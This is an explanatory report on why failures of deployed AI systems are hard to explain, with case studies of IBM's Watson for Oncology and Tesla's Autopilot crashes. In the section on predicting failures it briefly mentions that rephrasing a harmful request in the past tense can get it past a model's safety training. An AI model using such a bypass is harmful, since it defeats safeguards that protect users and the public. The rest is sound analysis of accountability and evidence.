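# Unexplained Failures in Deployed AI Systems: Why Their Causes Are Hard to Find and Who Answers for Them

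## What does it mean to say that an AI failure is unexplained?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions for hundreds of millions of people each week, help steer cars and advise doctors on treatment. They sometimes fail, and occasionally the people who built or ran them cannot explain why. Two products have become symbols of such failures: Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals to advise on cancer care, and Tesla's driver-assistance software. Companies that run chatbots have since published fuller accounts of faults in their services.

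A deployed AI system is a learned model (a program shaped by examples) in real use, together with the software, hardware, data feeds and people around it. A failure is any output or action that departs from the system's purpose, whether or not it hurts anyone. "Incident" is a narrower term that usually implies harm, although Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that its definition varies across laws and databases, above all in whether it includes near misses.

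### Written code and learned models

Suppose a ticket machine charges a 65-year-old the full adult fare. A programmer can step through the program and find the cause, a line that gives the discount only to passengers over 65 when it should start at 65. She corrects the line, buys the same ticket again and sees the right price.

A learned model contains no hand-written line of code to which a failure can be traced. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build these programs by having them learn from data instead of writing the instructions by hand. Most are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds in an example and measures how far the output is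 from the wanted one, and an algorithm then shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough examples, the outputs become useful. Language models are first trained to predict the next word in a text. Later stages often add a reward signal, a score that makes some outputs more likely and others less.

Nobody chooses a model's individual weights, and the largest models have billions or trillions of them. Bengio and colleagues add that such a model spreads information across many units, so researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. An engineer with full access could print every multiplication behind a wrong answer, but even that complete record would not explain why the answer was wrong.

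Because developers can learn so little from reading a model's weights, they rely on evaluation, a fixed set of tests that measures the model's behaviour before or after release. Good scores only partly predict how a model will perform in real use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. One common problem is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which people use it. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, give the hypothetical example of a phone app for spotting skin cancer. Its makers trained and tested it mainly on data from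 northern Europe, so it misses cancers on darker skin.

But much of a deployed system is ordinary written code. For example, ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A fault in the code around the models can be in a specific line, like the fault in the ticket machine, even though the user sees only a strange answer. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's internal incident records for *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. They report that worn-out graphics chips can make a language model return gibberish, and that unexpected output may come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a code defect or misuse. A strange answer is therefore poor evidence that the cause lies in the weights.

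### Unpredictable errors and unexplained ones

A system that makes a million decisions a day and is right 99.9% of the time will make, on average, 1,000 errors a day. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 32, so the count will fall between 937 and 1,063 on roughly 95% of days. An operator can therefore hire enough staff to handle the complaints, but nobody can predict which decisions will be wrong.

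Real errors are less orderly, because one bad data feed can spoil thousands of decisions together. The 99.9% figure also holds only while the decisions resemble those used to measure it. Still, the example shows that a particular error may be unpredictable even when the error rate is predictable, a distinction people often miss.

The rate of a failure can be predictable even if the failure never appeared in testing. If a model produces some dangerous output once in ten million requests, a trial of 10,000 requests has about a 0.1% chance of showing it, while a billion requests in service will produce about a hundred cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grew in a regular way with the number of queries, so the researchers could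 forecast the emergence of such behaviours at up to a thousand times the query volume they had tested.

Predicting a failure is different from explaining it afterwards, and people can do either without the other. In one of the Microsoft cases, an automatic monitor raised an alarm because too many calls to a service were failing. Presumably nobody had predicted this, but the diagnostic data attached to the alarm showed at once that an application's secret keys had expired. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues mention that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get it past a model's safety training. Anyone who can repeat the trick can predict the failure, but that does not help them explain why the training did not cover it.

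### Four levels of cause

"Why did it fail?" is really several questions, and an investigator may answer one and get nowhere with the next.

| Level of cause | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Course of events | What did the system receive, compute and do, and in what order? |
| Internal cause | What inside the system turned that input into that output? |
| Origin | Which data, training step, code or setting gave the system this behaviour? |
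| Organisational cause | Why did the fault get into service, and why did nobody catch it? |

An invented case shows how they differ. A fruit packer buys a grading machine. A camera photographs each apple, a learned model scores the photograph for rot, and an arm pushes every apple that scores above 0.8 into a waste bin. One day the machine throws away 4,000 sound apples before a worker notices.

It takes an hour to establish what happened. The machine's log, which stores photographs, scores and arm movements, shows that the camera worked, the scores were above 0.8 and the arm moved when it should have. The photographs also show a bright white spot on every apple. An electrician had fitted new lamps on Monday night.

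To find the internal cause, an engineer paints the white spot out of the photographs and runs them through the model again, and the scores drop to normal. This counterfactual test, which repeats a case with one thing changed, shows that the spot raised the scores, but not how the model's weights turn a white spot into a high score for rot. The internal cause is therefore half explained at best.

The engineer's theory is that the rotten apples in the training photographs may have been wet and shiny and the good ones dry, so the model learned to associate shine with rot. To check, she would have to look through those photographs and train the model again without the shiny ones. The manufacturer deleted the photographs two years ago, so she can't test her theory, though it may well be right.

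The organisational cause, by contrast, is fully documented. The manufacturer never tested the machine under other lamps, the manual has nothing on lighting, and in July a foreman switched off the alarm for high reject rates because it kept going off for no reason.

The packer can put the old lamps back and carry on, so the trouble can end without anyone having explained it. Engineers who run large services face the same pressure to carry on. Of the incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, code bugs were the root cause of 21.5%, but code changes ended only 7.6%. The engineers often preferred a faster fix, such as going back to an earlier version.

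Researchers who study AI incidents divide causes in related ways. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish technical, organisational and contextual factors. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) trace the failures of systems that take actions by themselves to the system's design, the context in which it ran and the mental demands of the task. They argue that investigators need activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools to tell these causes apart. One classification scheme that Sidhu and colleagues review labels each technical cause "known" or "potential". This practice is worth copying. Under it, the theory of the shiny apples would be labelled "potential" and stay that way. The accounts of Watson, Tesla and the chatbots each end with a statement of which of the four levels investigators settled.

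### Unexplained to whom?

The growers whose apples went into the bin know less about the failure than the packer does, and the packer knows less about the model than its manufacturer does. A failure can therefore be unexplained to one of them even though another knows its cause.

The developer produces the system. The operator, such as a hospital or the driver of a car, runs it in the real world. The public is everyone else, including patients, pedestrians and the journalists who report on failures. The developer and operator are the same organisation in almost 45% of incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases drawn mostly from news reports, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025).

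Where they differ, commercial secrecy is often the reason. *We're Not Done Yet*, a guide from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. An inmate with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation was denied parole because of an error in the data entered into the tool, and neither judges nor inmates know how it arrives at its scores. In Houston, teachers won a lawsuit over software that rated their work by arguing that they had no way to check a proprietary product. MITRE notes that unless a contract provides otherwise, the vendor keeps its training and validation processes private even from the agency that bought the product.

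Developers can also lack facts that their customers have. The manufacturer of the grading machine had no way of knowing about the lamps. Richards and colleagues describe a tool for predicting sepsis that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. If so, a full explanation needs facts from both the developer and the hospital.

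### Unknowable, unknown or unpublished

When an AI failure is called unexplained, it may be that no available method could find the cause. It may also be that nobody has found the cause because nobody looked or the evidence is gone, or that someone knows it and has not published it. The popular picture of AI as a black box assumes that the cause is usually unknowable, an assumption that needs to be tested by finding out how often each of these cases occurs.

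Bengio and colleagues write that even the developers of general-purpose models often cannot meaningfully explain a model's behaviour or anticipate specific ways in which it will fail. They list as a separate problem that developers do not disclose much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that arose and the results of internal tests. Developers may have fair reasons for this, such as security or the protection of trade secrets, but an outsider cannot tell whether they are unable to explain a failure or are withholding what they know.

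The Microsoft study comes closest to counting causes from inside a company. It covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Chen and colleagues attributed 27.2% of the serious ones to infrastructure, 24.5% to configuration, 21.5% to code bugs, 14.1% to the way customers used the service and 12.7% to mistakes by operating staff. These are ordinary engineering causes, mostly invisible from outside. The figures support little beyond that, though. The researchers chose only incidents whose records already held a detailed root cause, so the sample excludes every case in which engineers found none. Only 14.5% of the sample involved bad output from a model; the rest were slow or failed services. The paper also omits absolute numbers because of company policy.

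Counts made from the outside are weaker still. Richards and colleagues reviewed all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. Only 5.8% of new incidents have had a response recorded since the editors began tracking responses in 2023. The database defines a response as a public official statement from the developer or operator, but 97% of the reports tagged as responses did not meet that definition. The few that did promised improvement without disclosing what anyone had learned. A company can keep quiet whether or not it knows the cause, so its silence does not show which is the case. Incident records also cannot yield a failure rate because, as *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) points out, nobody knows how many systems are in use, and not every incident gets reported.

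Data like these can't show what percentage of failures fits each possibility, but individual cases can be classified if the right evidence exists. A claim that a cause is unknowable is credible only if people with full access to the model, the logs and the training data searched for it and failed. A claim that someone knew the cause and kept quiet needs a later disclosure, such as in a court file or a regulator's report. Without either kind of evidence, the cause can only be called unknown.

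## What went wrong with IBM's Watson for Oncology?

Before IBM offered Watson to hospitals, it built a computer of that name to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. In February 2011 the computer beat the show's two most famous champions, but it gave a memorable wrong answer in the category of US cities. Contestants had to name the city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle in that war. Both champions correctly answered Chicago. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, the computer answered "What is Toronto?????", and the question marks signalled low confidence.

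### A mistake with an answer key

IBM could explain much of this mistake. Watson searched a large store of text for candidate answers, gathered evidence for each and scored it with 50 programs. A model that IBM had trained on old clues then weighed the scores and turned them into a confidence figure. During development, the engineers kept the results of every stage in a database. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) describes how the engineers could compare two candidates for the same clue and see where their scores differed.

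David Ferrucci, who led the project, explained on a company blog that Watson gave the titles of *Jeopardy!* categories little weight because they only hint at the answer (Rashid, 2011, *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*). If the clue itself had included the words "US city", Watson would have given American cities more weight. Ferrucci thought it probably hadn't helped that several American towns are also called Toronto, or that the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League. Stephen Baker, a journalist who followed the project, told Roell in *The best books on Watson* that Watson gave category titles little weight because it had learned from statistics on past games how often they mislead. Under a heading about American novelists, for example, the right answer may be the title of a novel.

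IBM could have tested Ferrucci's remark about the words "US city" by adding them to the clue and running it again, but neither Rashid nor Baker mentions that anyone did. The two also disagree about Watson's confidence. Baker, quoted in Mind Matters' *Why did Watson think Toronto was in the U.S.A.?* (2019), puts it at 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago, while Rashid gives about 30%. The error probably didn't come from a single faulty part. Brown and colleagues found that removing any one of Watson's 50 scorers changed its accuracy on a large set of clues by less than 1%, but removing all 50 cut it from 71.1% to 50.0%.

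The organisational cause is clearer. IBM had a group, nicknamed the "dumb team", whose job was to steer Watson away from embarrassing answers. According to Baker, the developers considered having Watson respond that it didn't know, but had it guess instead. Watson would not have answered an ordinary clue at such low confidence, but the final round requires an answer.

IBM applied this kind of error analysis to medicine. Slides from IBM (2012) sort Watson's errors by the stage that failed, such as the search or the scoring. The method requires known correct answers, which a quiz supplies. But for many cancer patients several treatments are defensible, and much of the dispute over Watson for Oncology is about whose choice should count as correct.

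### How the software reached its advice

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK), a hospital in New York. The software took in facts about a patient, such as tumour stage, and sorted possible treatments into three colour-coded groups, which Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) describe in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*. Green treatments were "recommended" because clear evidence supported them. Yellow treatments were "for consideration" as possible alternatives. Red treatments were "not recommended" because they posed a specific danger to the patient or because there was clear evidence against them. The doctor made the final choice.

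IBM promoted Watson's ability to read ordinary language, but doctors did not always rely on that ability. For *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) had physicians type in each case by hand. The software did not cover 63 of their 373 patients with gastric cancer.

*The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role* reports that Watson's recommendations came from MSK's physicians, who told the system how to treat patients with particular characteristics. A 2026 review by Wu, Aseem and colleagues, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, likewise classes Watson for Oncology as a knowledge-based system with only limited machine learning. Watson had also taken in nearly 15 million pages of medical text by the end of 2015,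 which gave the false impression that it worked out treatments from the literature.

Much of Watson's advice, unlike advice based on a neural network's weights, could be traced to choices that particular doctors had made about particular cases. IBM could in principle have looked up those choices to find the cause of a bad recommendation.

### The slides of 2017

In June and July 2017 Andrew Norden, the deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, gave two internal presentations about Watson for Oncology. The slides circulated widely among the division's managers. A year later the American health-news site STAT, which had seen parts of the slides, published *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018).

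Norden's slides referred to "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", which IBM's medical specialists and customers had found. Norden largely blamed the training. Doctors at MSK had invented the patients in the training cases, and only one or two doctors per type of cancer had taught the system what to recommend. IBM had chosen the number of cases, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, without statistical advice. Some of MSK's choices also departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres whose recommendations oncologists often consult.

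One example in the slides was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug that carries the strongest type of warning on its American label because it can cause severe or fatal haemorrhage. Doctors should not give it to a patient who is bleeding seriously. Unusually for a treatment recommendation, this one can be judged wrong regardless of local practice.

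MSK replied that it believed this recommendation had come up in IBM's system testing and that no real patient had received it. It also defended the invented cases. Developers had started with real patients' records in 2014, but IBM decided that invented ones would work better, because old records reflect old standards of care and show only the treatments that patients happened to get. IBM told STAT that it had released 11 software updates in the previous year, which included national guidelines for several cancers. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) quotes a fuller statement, in which the company called the report "not an accurate or timely representation" and said that its oncology and genomics products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients.

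Some reports are too certain that the bad advice harmed no one. STAT wrote only that the documents did not mention harm to patients, and it had seen only portions of them. Morris changed this to a claim that no patients were harmed. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* applied MSK's reply about the bleeding patient to all the unsafe recommendations in the slides. The evidence supports neither version, but it also doesn't show that anyone was hurt.

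That same summer, IBM described the product very differently in public. The general manager of Watson Health told STAT in June 2017 that doctors would revolt if she took Watson away, but a doctor at a Florida hospital had told IBM that his hospital bought it for marketing and couldn't use it for most cases. IBM suggested on its website that the advice drew on thousands of historical cases. As late as 2018, a senior vice president said that Watson had taken in all of MSK's historical patient data.

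IBM's partnership with MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas also had problems. The trade publication Healthcare Dive cites a 2017 Forbes report that the project was missing its goals and that the hospital was seeking bids from contractors who might replace IBM. This is weak evidence about the quality of Watson's advice, because a software project can miss its goals even if its treatment recommendations are sound.

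### What agreement with doctors can show

Hospitals tested Watson for Oncology by comparing its advice with their own doctors' choices, and called the rate of agreement "concordance". Wu and colleagues found 26 such studies, from China, South Korea, Thailand, India and the United States. Most were retrospective, meaning that researchers entered past patients' cases into the software and compared its advice with the treatment on file. The table gives some of their figures.

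| Country and cancer | Patients | Compared with | Agreement on "recommended" alone | Agreement including "for consideration" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India, breast | 638 | Team of specialists | 62% | 93% |
| China, breast | 1,301 | Usual practice | 25.1% | 69.4% |
| China, lung | 310 | Usual practice | 34.5% | 85.2% |
| China, gastric | 235 | Team of specialists | 43% | 54.5% |
| South Korea, colorectal | 656 | Team of specialists | 48.9% | 65.8% |
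| United States, breast | 88 | Individual oncologists | 78.5% | 87.9% |

Agreement varies even more in smaller groups. A Thai study found agreement of 59.5% in breast cancer and 86.2% in rectal cancer. Wu and colleagues give Watson's lowest rate as 23.2%, among 95 South Korean breast cancer patients, but their data also show a rate of 11.9% among 42 Chinese gastric cancer patients.

Zhou and colleagues pooled 1,738 cases for which they had complete results. The doctors' choice was in Watson's "recommended" group in 55.2% of cases and in its "for consideration" group in another 28.9%. A hospital could therefore report 55% or 84% agreement for the same patients, depending on whether it counted the second group. In 9.6% of cases the doctors had chosen a treatment that Watson advised against, and in the remaining 6.3% the software did not cover the case.

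IBM used studies of this kind to promote the product. Norden wrote in his slides that the studies' design made "negative findings unlikely", and he warned that a rigorous study would be risky for the business.

A disagreement between Watson and doctors doesn't show who was wrong. Watson and the specialists agreed on treatment for only 27.5% of a group of 102 Chinese women with metastatic breast cancer. In 40.5% of the disagreements, they differed because Watson favoured a class of drugs that China had not yet approved. In another 43.2%, Watson proposed a single chemotherapy drug where the doctors preferred a combination. The first kind of disagreement made Watson's advice useless in that hospital, but it isn't evidence about Watson's medical judgement. The second kind might be a mistake by Watson, a mistake by the doctors or a difference of opinion between two competent schools.

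Agreement between Watson and doctors can also change for reasons that have little to do with the software. When South Korean insurance began to cover a newer class of drugs for colorectal cancer, local doctors adopted them, but Watson kept recommending the older regimens. Agreement in metastatic disease fell from 64.2% to 20.3%.

Several studies found less agreement for patients over 70 or 75, which is just as ambiguous, since Watson may have overlooked frailty or doctors may undertreat older patients. Agreement can also be high because doctors follow Watson's advice. In an American study of 88 breast cancer cases, *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, oncologists with little experience of breast cancer agreed with Watson 62.5% of the time before they saw its advice and 87.9% afterwards. The breast cancer experts' agreement stayed at 80.8%. The less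 experienced oncologists may have learned something, but they might have followed bad advice too.

In a study of 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients, Watson and the doctors disagreed on 44%. The doctors attributed a third of those disagreements to Watson's advice not following the NCCN guidelines, an outside standard. That is about 290 patients, or one in seven of those studied. The doctors were judging their own disagreements with Watson, and a departure from guidelines isn't always an error, but the finding matches what Norden reported from inside IBM.

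Patient outcomes would be even better evidence. Tian and colleagues found that gastric cancer patients lived 30.0 months on average when their treatment matched Watson's advice and 16.4 months when it did not. The difference may not be due to the advice, because patients were not randomly assigned to treatments and those whose doctors departed from Watson's advice may have been sicker to begin with. Wu and colleagues raise this problem about a colorectal cancer study with a similar result, in which advanced disease was associated with both lower agreement with Watson and shorter survival.

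### Telling the explanations apart

The bad advice that STAT reported had several possible explanations: the invented cases, the small number of experts, the habits of one hospital, poor reading of patients' records and overselling. More than one could be true, and most commentary simply lists them. But most of them predict different things, and IBM could have checked several with material that it or MSK already had.

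The obvious way to test the effect of the invented cases is to train the system twice, once on invented patients and once on real records, with the same doctors choosing the treatments, and compare the results on new patients. MSK had real records, and developers had used them in 2014. IBM evidently made some comparison before it changed course, but MSK's statement to STAT included no results. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor whom STAT interviewed, wanted proof that the invented patients resembled real ones. Without that evidence, nobody can say whether using them was a serious fault or a reasonable choice.

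A shortage of training cases may not have been Watson's main problem. If it had been, Watson should have done worst on ovarian cancer, which had the fewest training cases in Norden's slides. But in the Chinese study of seven cancers, agreement was highest for ovarian cancer, at 95.8%, compared with 81.3% for lung cancer, which had the most training cases. The study included only 24 ovarian patients, however, and agreement is a poor measure of quality for the reasons above. Ovarian cancer may also offer fewer treatments to disagree about.

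IBM could have shown the same invented patients to other specialists at MSK to separate the judgement of one or two doctors from the habits of the whole hospital. Disagreement among those specialists would suggest individual judgement, while agreement among them but not with outsiders would suggest the hospital's habits. The American study of 88 cases offers faint evidence for the hospital's habits. An expert who had worked at MSK agreed with Watson 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.1).

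Poor reading of records cannot explain the disagreements in Tian's study, because physicians typed the cases in. In the South Korean study with 23.2% agreement, however, Watson's advice came much closer to the doctors' when the researchers added the results of a gene test. This was in effect a counterfactual test, and it suggests that some apparent errors of judgement were due to missing information. Researchers could have run a similar test on the bleeding patient's case by deleting the bleeding from his record. If Watson still recommended bevacizumab, it had not used that fact. If the recommendation changed, Watson had used the fact but given it the wrong weight, which would be harder to explain.

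IBM could also have used its 11 updates to look for the cause. Norden had proposed basing the recommendations on standard guidelines and marking MSK's own preferences separately. IBM did add national guidelines for some cancers, so it could have run the unsafe cases through the versions from before and after that change. If the recommendations had improved only for those cancers, that would have been good evidence that MSK's choices were the problem.

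Overselling can explain why hospitals bought the product before anyone had shown that it helped patients, and why IBM had little reason to run the study that Norden thought risky. It cannot explain why the program would recommend the wrong drug.

### What investigators settled

It is easier for a hospital to check a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors may disagree about the exact definition, but patients soon develop the condition or they don't, so the hospital can count missed cases and false alarms. Such counts made it possible to show that the sepsis tool Richards and colleagues describe fell short of its developer's claims, but they don't explain why. The hospital's patients may have differed from those in the training data, the hospital may have set the tool up badly, as the developer's reply about tailoring implies, or the developer may have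 measured accuracy too generously. Testing the hospital's installation on data from the developer's own test patients would help narrow this down. If the tool did as well as advertised on them, the shortfall would probably be due to differences between the patients.

Nobody has published a comparable count of Watson for Oncology's errors that all sides accept. For the bleeding patient, only the input and output are known from the course of events, and the internal cause is unknown. The origin is only "potential". Norden had inside access and good reason to blame the training, but the parts of his slides that STAT published contain no test that isolates it. For "Toronto", by contrast, the course of events is known in outline, and Ferrucci and Baker offer a plausible internal cause and origin that IBM could have tested.

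The best-documented cause of Watson for Oncology's failure is organisational. IBM sold the product while its managers had slides describing unsafe advice, inadequate training cases and studies unlikely to reveal faults. Hospitals and patients learned of these problems only when the slides leaked. They had gone a year without an explanation, much of which IBM already had.

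## What caused the crashes of Teslas under driver assistance?

Tesla crashes should be among the easier failures of deployed AI systems for outsiders to explain fully. Everyone agrees that a car should not drive into a concrete barrier, whereas doctors can disagree about whether Watson for Oncology gave bad advice. Cars also record their speed and steering, and investigators can often recover this data from the wreck.

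Two federal agencies have looked for explanations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can require manufacturers to recall cars with safety defects.

### What the software does and what the driver must do

Tesla offers two driver-assistance packages. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also makes turns, changes lanes and follows a route. Despite the names, the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over at any moment. Both systems are classed as Level 2 on the industry's standard scale of automation.

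Autopilot had three main parts in 2018, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). Cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors monitored the surroundings, a computer worked out instructions, and a third set of components passed them to the steering, brakes and motors. The software used lane markings in the camera image to predict the path of the lane, and Autosteer usually steered the car toward the middle of it. A vehicle directly ahead could also influence the steering.

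In such a system, neural networks trained on road images turn pixels into estimates of where the lane lines and vehicles are. Other software uses these estimates to choose a steering angle and a speed, although in newer versions of FSD, neural networks also choose much of the path. A wrong estimate can therefore move the steering wheel even when the ordinary code works as intended.

Before using Autosteer, drivers had to acknowledge an on-screen notice that described it as a "Beta" feature for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic. Yet Tesla let drivers switch it on wherever the car could detect lane markings.

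The car checked for an attentive driver by measuring torque, or twisting force, on the steering wheel. On a divided highway, at more than 45 mph and behind another vehicle, a driver could apply no torque for three minutes before a warning light flashed. At 65 mph, a car covers more than three miles in that time. A chime sounded 15 seconds after the light, and a second chime 10 seconds after that. If the driver did nothing for five more seconds, the car slowed to a stop in its lane.

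### The Mountain View crash

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving his Tesla Model X to work on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. An exit lane split off to the left ahead of him. The two lanes were separated by a gore, a long triangle of pavement that no traffic should enter, with a concrete barrier at its far end. NTSB investigators reconstructed the last ten seconds before the crash from a memory card in the car.

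| Time before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 10 to 6 seconds | The Tesla followed another vehicle at 64 to 66 mph, about 83 feet behind it. The driver had set the cruise speed to 75 mph. |
| 5.9 seconds | Autosteer turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left, towards the gore. The car detected no torque from the driver's hands. |
| 3.9 seconds | The Tesla was fully inside the gore and no longer detected a vehicle ahead. It began to accelerate from 61.9 mph. |
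| Impact | The Tesla hit the end of the barrier at 70.8 mph. It had given no collision warning, and neither the car nor the driver had braked. |

The driver died in hospital that afternoon.

NTSB could explain why the car accelerated. The car had been travelling below its set speed only because of the vehicle in front, so when it stopped detecting that vehicle, cruise control sped the car up as designed. NTSB could also explain why the car did not brake. Tesla, like most manufacturers, had designed and tested its collision warnings and emergency braking mainly to recognise vehicles, but the object ahead was a crash attenuator, a device that crumples to soften an impact with the barrier.

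The turn to the left is harder to explain. NTSB tried to find out why Autosteer made it, but conceded that "an exact reason is not known". One clue is that the line between the gore and the driver's lane had faded along the first half of the gore, while the line on the gore's far side was much easier to see. If the software mistook the far line for the edge of the lane, it would have steered left to centre the car.

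Tesla's engineers offered a similar theory in correspondence, although NTSB had removed the company as a party to the investigation in April 2018. They thought Autosteer had probably lost its prediction of the lane lines for a moment, or picked up a stronger line on the left of the gore, or both.

Bright sun was also shining towards the front camera. Investigators judged that it would have caused a person at most discomfort, but they could not determine its effect on the vision system. A dashcam in another car showed the vehicle ahead staying in its lane, so Autosteer had not followed that vehicle into the gore.

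The driver had complained about this spot four days before the crash, texting a friend that Autopilot had almost led him to hit the median again. In 15 days of the car's data, the NTSB found two similar turns to the left, on 27 February and 19 March, both apparently near the gore. Each time he steered back within two seconds. A recurring error suggests a lasting cause at that place, such as worn paint, but it does not rule out the sun, because he made both trips on his morning commute.

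A counterfactual test could have helped separate these explanations. Engineers could have driven a car with the same software past the gore on a cloudy morning, then again in sunshine after road crews had repainted the line. NTSB's analysis of the steering mentions no such test. Tesla told NTSB that painting stripes inside the gore would not have changed how the software in use at the time behaved, though it might have helped later versions. Tesla has since updated its lane detection, but NTSB did not know whether the new software would have prevented the crash.

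The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with Autopilot "steering the sport utility vehicle into a highway gore area due to system limitations". A related finding traces those limitations to the vision system's processing software but doesn't explain why the software erred. Even if the worn line was to blame, nobody has published which feature of the model made it follow the brighter line, or whether its training data included enough gore areas with faded markings.

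NTSB was far more specific about people and organisations. It found that the driver had probably been playing a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. The car had detected no steering torque from his hands for 34.4% of the time Autopilot was on during the trip. NTSB called steering torque a poor measure of attention and criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. NTSB had recommended changes on both points in 2017 and rated Tesla's response unacceptable.

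The California Highway Patrol was also partly responsible. Another car had crushed the attenuator 11 days earlier, and the patrol failed to report the damage. The NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working.

### Braking for no visible reason

The car at Mountain View did not brake for a real obstacle. Thousands of Tesla owners have complained of the opposite error, called phantom braking, in which the car brakes suddenly on an empty road. Suppose that a car brakes whenever its estimate of the chance that something is in the way passes a threshold. If engineers lower the threshold, the car will miss fewer obstacles but brake for more shadows, and raising it has the reverse effect. Reducing both errors at once requires a better model or better sensors.

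NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in February 2022, covering 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The agency noted then that owners were reporting braking without warning, "at random, and often repeatedly in a single drive cycle". By the time it closed the inquiry in June 2026, it had counted about 25,900 separate incidents, nearly all from Tesla's own records, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Typically, a car on a highway lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

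Many of the complaints about the braking describe fast roads on sunny days, with shadows on the pavement. NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The software may have braked because it mistook shadows for obstacles and no longer had radar to correct the error.

NHTSA did not claim as much, and the theory is only "potential". Tesla could test it by editing the shadows out of recorded drives and rerunning the software on them. It could also compare similar cars built just before and just after the change.

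Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have worked, but complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake unexpectedly. Complaints had risen around the time of a recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage, so some of the later decline may reflect fading publicity. NHTSA closed the case because the danger to drivers was low, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists. Reported incidents largely stopped without a public explanation.

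### The Autopilot inquiry and the recall

NHTSA's biggest completed investigation of Tesla began in August 2021, after cars on Autopilot crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working. By August 2023, the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use at the time or shortly before. The table uses the categories from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

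| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | none listed |
| Driver seems to have switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | none listed |
| Crash involving a test version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or had nothing to do with the crash | 81 | 7 |
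| Indeterminate | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | none listed |

NHTSA excluded 377 of these crashes from its analysis because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on, or the evidence was inconclusive. The excluded crashes include 15 of the 29 fatal ones, so counting every crash linked to Autopilot greatly overstates how many NHTSA attributed to it. NHTSA could not classify about one crash in seven, even with access to many of Tesla's logs and videos.

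The accidental switch-offs were an ordinary cause of crashes, though outsiders could easily mistake them for a mysterious one. Explaining these crashes doesn't require looking inside a neural network. When a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer shut off but cruise control stayed on. The car then drifted out of its lane at speed, apparently while the driver believed Autosteer was still steering. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer. In the other manufacturers' cars that NHTSA tested, lane-keeping paused when the driver steered and then resumed by itself.

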